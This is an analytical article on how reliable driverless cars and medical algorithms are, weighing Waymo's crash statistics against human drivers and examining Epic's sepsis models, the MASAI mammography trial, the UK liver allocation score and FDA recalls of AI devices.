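The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. The researchers had to allow for a large difference in how driverless-car companies and human drivers report crashes. From 2021, federal rules made the companies report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers report far less. About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Dividing reported crashes by miles driven would therefore make a driverless car look much worse than a person who drove equally well.

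The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event did not amount to a crash. They dropped two more because they had no usable description.

The researchers read the description of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the attention that a company's name on the door attracts. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They classed 80 incidents as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable. They counted both groups, which makes the driverless cars look less safe than counting only the first would.

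Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the comparison of rates covers its cars alone. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. For human drivers, the researchers took police records from the same urban areas and years, covering 222 billion miles. They left out freeways on both sides and counted every vehicle involved in a crash, whoever caused it:

| | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
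|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower. Austin's figure is based on two crashes, so it means very little. In San Francisco, 25 crashes are just enough to show that Waymo did better than human drivers, but the advantage could be from 4% to 58%.

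Waymo drives a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers do. This could distort the total, as a changing mix of easy and hard roads can, but the effect here is small. If Waymo's cars had crashed at each city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The result depends much more on how the researchers read the descriptions. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes that they were confident about gives a rate of 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 driverless incidents gives 7.4, nearly twice the human rate. The researchers' own count lies between these extremes. The federal reports offer some support for it, since they mention police involvement for 68% of the incidents that the researchers judged reportable, but only 16% of those they judged not reportable.

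### How fair is the comparison?

In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. This helps to explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its advantage in crashes where an airbag inflates is about as large as its advantage in crashes with injuries. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

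It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Waymo did better because it drove on slower roads. Almost half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no mileage by speed limit for either group. They also had to compare Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas. In the San Francisco region, Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Denser districts generally have more crashes per mile, so this mismatch probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

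The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's overall crash rate would be 37% lower than theirs, but its San Francisco rate would be 30% higher.

### What Waymo reports about itself

Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with an airbag inflating in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

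The injury figure is almost the same as the IIHS one, but the two calculations use different human crash rates. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes, uses the city's own records, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make the human rate five times as high. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on them, but IIHS still found 76% fewer using the lower human rate.

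Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they come from people seeking compensation. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that it did with the insurer Swiss Re. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

Sceptics cited in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) warn that companies have an incentive to leave out or misclassify incidents. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifying number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. But it also writes the crash descriptions, which outsiders can seldom check.

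Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the descriptions of 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more someone hit a stationary Waymo from another direction. The review found only one in which a moving Waymo ran into someone and might plausibly share the blame. In January 2026 a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, whose injuries were minor. Federal investigators are examining the crash, which happened near a school at drop-off time.

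Most of Waymo's other apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where the car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

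Nobody touched the Waymo, so the company does not count this crash in its comparison with human drivers. Waymo explains that police databases also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. The rule treats both sides alike, but it hides a difference if Waymo's cars cause such crashes more often than people do. That is possible, because their typical mistake is stopping in a bad place. Crashes in which someone does hit the Waymo are counted. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, a smaller advantage than at intersections, where they had 96% fewer.

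### Is Waymo's crash rate falling?

The IIHS data include enough driving to compare two years. Waymo's cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 9.12 million miles in 2023, or 1.75 per million, and 47 in 40 million miles in 2024, or 1.18 per million. The second rate is 0.67 times the first. To see how far chance could have moved this ratio, one divides and multiplies it by

e^(1.96 × √(1/16 + 1/47)) ≈ 1.76

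which gives a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 1.18. The true rate could have fallen by more than half or risen by 18%. The human rate hardly changed, at 4.09 in 2023 and 4.02 in 2024.

In 2024 Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it crashed more often than in Phoenix. Applying each city's 2024 rate to the 2023 mix of cities increases the estimated fall in the crash rate from 33% to 38%, but the uncertainty interval still includes no change. The rate of crashes with injuries fell more steeply, with 6 crashes in 2023 and 8 in 2024, when Waymo drove more than four times as far. If the underlying rate had been constant, the chance that at least 6 of these 14 crashes would happen in 2023 would be about 3%. This suggests that the rate fell, but the evidence is fragile, because moving one crash from 2023 to 2024 would raise that chance to 10%.

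Waymo's advantage over human drivers has not grown steadily from study to study. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's forerunners, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. A 2024 paper by Waymo's researchers put the figure at 55% after 7.1 million miles, and the latest IIHS study puts it at 68%. The three used different methods, so the differences in their results may have little to do with the cars. However, the IIHS data show an advantage of 57% for 2023, the year Waymo passed 7.1 million miles, which is close to what Waymo's researchers found, and 71% for 2024.

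The strongest evidence of improvement is the falling rate of crashes that inflate an airbag. An older answer on Waymo's website lists 34 such crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, a distance the company reached in 2025. The total by June 2026 was 79, so 45 happened in the next 200 million miles. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.22 per million miles, a drop of 53%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 70%. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the same streets would have had about 1.6 per million miles in both periods, so easier roads do not seem to explain the drop.

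The calculation assumes that Waymo counted crashes the same way each time. Waymo now leaves out cars hit while parked, for example, and if the older count included them, part of the fall comes from the change in counting. A change in counting rules is unlikely to account for half of all airbag crashes, but Waymo could settle the matter by publishing its rates for each year.

### Reporting rules and disengagements

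Raw crash reports suggest a far larger improvement. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put many more cars on the road there. But according to the Los Angeles Times, its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

Much of that fall probably has nothing to do with driving. On 16 June 2025 federal regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the older incidents too minor for a reasonable person to report, so the new rule could remove a large share of reports even if the cars drove as before. The starting figure also looks too high. In 2023 all companies together had 224 incidents that met the IIHS study's conditions. Even if every one had involved a driverless Waymo, the rate would have been about 25 per million miles.

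California's disengagement reports are an even worse guide. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test driverless cars to report how many times their safety drivers take over. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, which may differ in where they test and how cautious their safety drivers are.

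The reports also leave out cars that operate under a deployment permit, including those in Waymo's paid service. Once a company's cars drive well in an area, it may deploy them there, which removes them from the figures, and continue testing where they still struggle. Improvements in its cars could therefore raise its reported disengagement rate.

The California DMV has now dropped the requirement because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The state adopted new rules in April 2026, which according to Automotive Fleet require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage. Hard braking is as ambiguous as any other near miss. Mileage should be more useful, because outsiders could use it to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

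### Deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with a fatal crash rate almost three times that of human drivers.

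That record has since ended. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos. In each, the Waymo was empty and apparently not at fault. In the first, a human driver in San Francisco hit the back of a Waymo in standstill traffic, and the crash involved at least five other vehicles. The Los Angeles Times gives the date only as "January", which must mean January 2025, because the newspaper calls it the first such crash and places the second in 2025. In the second, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo.

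The San Francisco and Arizona crashes both happened within Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026. That is 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate of 2.2, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7 and so includes the human rate. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over the same distance, with only a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is moderately good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it weakens quickly if the human rate is lower on the streets that Waymo uses. If that rate were 1.5 per 100 million miles, the chance of two or fewer would be 23%.

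Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to judge. It has now covered almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 would be enough, but their figure assumed no deaths. If fatal crashes continue at the present rate, the interval should exclude 2.2 after roughly 400 million miles.

The comparison could be limited to fatal crashes in which the driver was at fault, but the same limit would have to apply to Waymo and to humans. Waymo's cars have been at fault in no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the upper limit on their at-fault rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, their rate would also be 1.1.

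The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show that deaths have fallen by as much. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. If both fatal crashes are among the three, a far larger share of Waymo's serious crashes killed someone than is usual for human drivers, though three crashes are too few to establish a pattern. The count may also soon rise. Waymo reported no serious injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles up to June 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that a woman was critically injured in Los Angeles the following month when, by Waymo's account, another car hit a pedestrian and then swerved into one of its vehicles.

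### Cruise, Tesla and Zoox

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month in San Francisco, another vehicle hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had not detected where she was. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and lost its California permits for them. Federal regulators later found that it had not fully reported the crash.

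Cruise never published enough mileage data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate, but its departure still affects the totals. The study counted 38 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise in 2023 and none in 2024, while Waymo's count rose from 16 to 47. The combined total fell from 54 to 47, so the industry appeared to have fewer crashes even though Waymo, the only company left in the count, had nearly three times as many.

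Amazon's Zoox had 53 incidents in the IIHS data, 10 of them at least possibly police-reportable, and had reported 18 crashes in California in 2026 when the Los Angeles Times examined the records. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review the following spring, but it redacts most of the important details. These counts are small because the fleets are small, and we can learn almost nothing about safety from them without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Even with mileage, a fair comparison would have to account for differences such as operating hours, since Tesla's taxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

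Waymo's record also can't show how safe other companies' cars are, because their technology differs. Tesla doesn't use lidar, the laser-based sensor that Waymo and Zoox both use, and each company writes its own software. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

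### Recalls and service pauses

Some dangerous mistakes rarely cause a crash, so they barely affect crash rates. They appear in recalls, which for Waymo usually mean a software update to its own fleet. In December 2025 it issued a recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for a flooded road without stopping, as one did in San Antonio, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 because they could drive past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

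By October Waymo's cars were back, and the problem returned. Eight cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo then restricted where its cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways that month and that the company stopped using freeways throughout the United States.

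Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other followed a collision in May, when a car stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove on. Federal regulators also opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

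More recalls do not by themselves mean that the cars are getting worse, because Waymo now drives far more, on new kinds of road, and under closer scrutiny. Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, and nobody knows how often they do so per mile. But the repeated failures show that a company can release a fix and wrongly believe that it works. Every car with the same software then has the same fault. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so its low crash rates do not show how safe the cars are on the freeways that they have had to leave.

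## How dependable are the algorithms used in hospitals?

Hospitals publish far less about their algorithms than Waymo does about its cars, so nobody can calculate an overall failure rate for medical software. Most of the evidence comes from studies of single products, and the results differ widely. A sepsis alarm used by hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it. But in a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than those who did not, and their workload from reading scans was 44% lower.

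### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that gives every patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their figures give this table:

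| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had recognised many of the cases it caught without the model. Only 183 patients with a correct alert had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

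Epic had reported much better results, scoring the model at 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Karandeep Singh, who led their work, explained that Epic and his team had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan researchers discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is useless by then.

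The comment *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites an evaluation of a model that predicts sepsis. The model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data, 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it could use only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. The comment also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, partly because they were busy.

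The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Michigan may therefore have been a hard test for the model. It might have done better in hospitals with fewer such patients, but few hospitals had checked.

### Is the second version better?

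Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic says 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The best comparison of the two versions is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Both versions ran on the same patients, so a change in the mix of patients cannot explain the difference. The old version's ranking score was between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the health system, and the new one's was between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had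 sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one.

The study may have favoured the new version, because staff saw alerts only from that version and the researchers counted a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt doctors to place the orders that made it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small.

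The new version is a real improvement, but it still misses many patients. It cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before it could give one. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total. The threshold needed to catch 60% also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases and might not have noticed.

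The number of false alarms depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. A patient who stays for a week receives 672 scores, but researchers usually use only the highest, which hides how often alarms would interrupt the staff. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways at three hospitals near Boston. Per patient, the ranking score was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the ranking score was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

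Hospitals often silence an alarm for some hours after it sounds. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, this lowered the model's ranking score to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later true one. The hospitals they studied had not retrained the model on their own patients, which may be why it did worse than in the four-system study. Even in that study, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours.

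A ranking score can also be high because many of the patients are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. It scored 0.89 overall, but 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among people admitted through that department, for whom doctors would need the help most, it scored 0.75. The overall score also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis, the strictest of which gave 2,366 cases and the loosest 5,832.

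None of these studies shows whether the second version saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that it typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised them, depending on the health system. That is enough time to treat a patient sooner if someone acts on the alert.

### Did TREWS save lives?

Few researchers have studied what happens to patients after a sepsis alarm sounds. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured real-world clinical effects. One of these was about TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors.

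Adams and colleagues published the main TREWS study in 2022. At several hospitals, they compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The first group had fewer deaths and recovered organ function sooner.

This is much better evidence than a ranking score, but the hospitals did not choose at random which alerts would get a quick response. Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis and that a quick response makes no difference. Half have typical symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. If clinicians respond quickly to 400 of the typical patients and 200 of the confusing ones, the results are:

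| | Typical | Confusing | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Slow or no response | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

A quick response to an alert can seem to save about four patients in every 100 even when it saves nobody, if the patients who received it were already more likely to survive. Researchers can correct for differences that appear in the records, such as age and blood pressure, but not for everything a nurse notices at the bedside. A ward that answers alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways. The sepsis alert system TREWS probably did help, since early treatment of sepsis is known to work, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

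Random allocation would solve this problem. The only randomised study among the three, in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. This shows that an alarm can speed up treatment, but it is weaker evidence about deaths, and the study tested a different alarm in a single hospital.

An alarm that works well in one hospital may also be hard to transfer to another. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to use TREWScore, a forerunner of TREWS, at a hospital in the Netherlands. The researchers had difficulty matching the patients, measurements and outcome definition to those in the original study.

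### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has produced stronger evidence. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

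The main risk was that radiologists would miss cancers that a second reader would have seen. The researchers therefore counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

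| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI method. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that the AI method is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it may be better.

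The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The trial's results imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening round, in which case earlier treatment may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell these cases apart, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

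Even so, MASAI is the kind of test one would want before delegating such a decision, because it compared the whole process, including the radiologists, with the process it would replace. Its result applies to one product in one country. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, so the trial is weaker evidence about later versions. The trial also can't rule out that radiologists will lose some skill after years of working with the software.

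### An algorithm that allocates livers

A sepsis alarm can be wrong about whether a patient has sepsis, whereas the British liver score estimates how much life a patient would gain from a transplant. Nobody can fully observe that gain, because if the patient receives the liver, we never learn how long she would have lived without it.

Transplant patients are commonly ranked by need (who is most likely to die without a transplant), utility (who is likely to live longest after one) or benefit (whose life it would extend the most). The British Liver Trust explains that the national scheme uses benefit. Allen and colleagues report that before 2018, centres received livers by region and generally ranked their own patients by need.

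The score uses two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. For each liver and each patient, it is in essence

benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

and the scheme offers the liver first to the patient with the highest result. But the calculation looks only five years ahead, because there was little longer-term data when the scheme began. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups argue that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. An invented example shows how:

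| | Patient aged 60 | Patient aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 1 year | 2 years |
| Expected survival with one, counting five years at most | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| Benefit within five years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Expected survival with one, with no limit | 12 years | 35 years |
| Benefit with no limit | 11 years | 33 years |

The score ranks the older patient first, although the younger one would gain three times as many years of life. If the aim is to save the most years of life, this ranking would be wrong even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, as with the American algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness.

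After the scheme began, the share of livers going to older patients rose and the share going to younger patients fell. In the scheme's defence, the death rate on the waiting list became about equal across ages, and short-term deaths fell. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims for the scheme, fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life from the available livers. The five-year limit is hard to defend under the second aim now that longer records exist. Removing it would also have drawbacks. Predictions for 20 years ahead are less certain, and older patients who are close to death might lose livers to young people who could safely wait.

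NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates used to calculate the score in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* argues for more transparency, so that patients and doctors can understand why the score ranks people as it does. This would make errors easier to find, but it wouldn't settle whose survival should count most.

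It is also hard to tell how much good the score itself has done, because the scheme began offering livers nationally at the same time as it introduced the score, and either change could have reduced deaths. Allen and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating who would have received livers under different ranking rules, but their simulation depends on the same kind of survival models as the score.

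### What device recalls show

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a study on patients.

The FDA's recall database is the nearest thing to a national record of failures. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices to the database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events. About 43% happened within a year of authorisation, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

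Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, so that 43% does not mean that nearly half of devices fail that early. Early recalls would be common even if the risk stayed constant, because companies have introduced many AI devices recently and a large share of the devices' time on the market was in their first year or two. Allowing for time on the market, Lee and colleagues calculated that 96.6% of devices remained free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This decline suggests that ordinary use reveals faults that authorisation did not.

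Recall counts aren't failure rates, because nobody divides them by the number of patients. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, perhaps partly because hospitals use their devices more. A company that investigates complaints carefully may also issue more recalls than one that ignores them, and Lee and colleagues note that software updates don't appear in the count unless someone labels them as recalls. Some recalls have nothing to do with AI, such as one for an ultrasound probe whose handle might crack.

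A recall count also excludes errors that the maker considers normal. If a sepsis alarm misses 40% of cases, as expected at its alert threshold, it is working as designed and there may be nothing to recall.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that he considers the lack of required trials one of the most important causes of recalls. A later study supports this view less strongly. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so their true rate could be somewhat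 lower or several times higher than that of devices with published studies. The paper concludes that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall", which is a stronger claim than these figures justify.

Both results could also arise even if poor testing did not cause any faults. For instance, large manufacturers may skip clinical studies for routine upgrades to scanners, and scanners have many mechanical parts that can lead to a recall. Even if poor testing does not lead to recalls, there is still reason to test devices on patients, because a study can reveal missed diagnoses that would never cause a recall.

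### Is medical AI becoming more dependable?

The second Epic model is clearly better than the first, and MASAI shows that developers and hospitals can produce strong evidence when they choose to. But most devices lack evidence this strong. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The public record mentioned a clinical performance study for 56% of them. For almost a quarter, the company stated that it had done none, and for almost a fifth, the record had no information either way.

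Many of the studies were weak. The most common design was retrospective, in which researchers ran the device on old records or images. As the pneumonia networks showed, such a test can miss a shortcut. Fewer than a third of the studies gave information on men and women separately, and fewer than a quarter did so by age. Of the 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, only six reported data from a randomised trial in their summaries, and three reported outcomes for patients.

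The number of devices on the FDA's list grew by 37% in about a year, from 691 in July 2023 to 950 in August 2024. Companies are developing more products, and perhaps have become better at getting them authorised. This growth is little evidence that a typical device is more accurate than one from five years ago. Testing that would require running old and new devices on the same patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did with the two Epic models.

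Monitoring after authorisation is also limited. For those 691 devices, the FDA's database held 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. These numbers are very low, but the reports are probably incomplete, because doctors may never learn of a miss or may not blame the software for it. Lee and colleagues suggest authorisations that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory evidence. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on when a 510(k) application should include clinical data, but had not finalised it by August 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

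American rules now make it easier to update a device. Normally, a company needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them, and the risks of each. The company can then make those changes without applying again. For example, it might retrain scan-reading software on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version if it passes the agreed tests.

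These plans should help devices keep up with changes in patients and equipment, but they also mean that hospitals may use a version the FDA has never examined, relying on the company's own tests. If those tests use old images from a few hospitals, the company could release a worse version without knowing it. The plans would be more reassuring if companies had to publish how each version performs after release.

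### What hospitals do not publish

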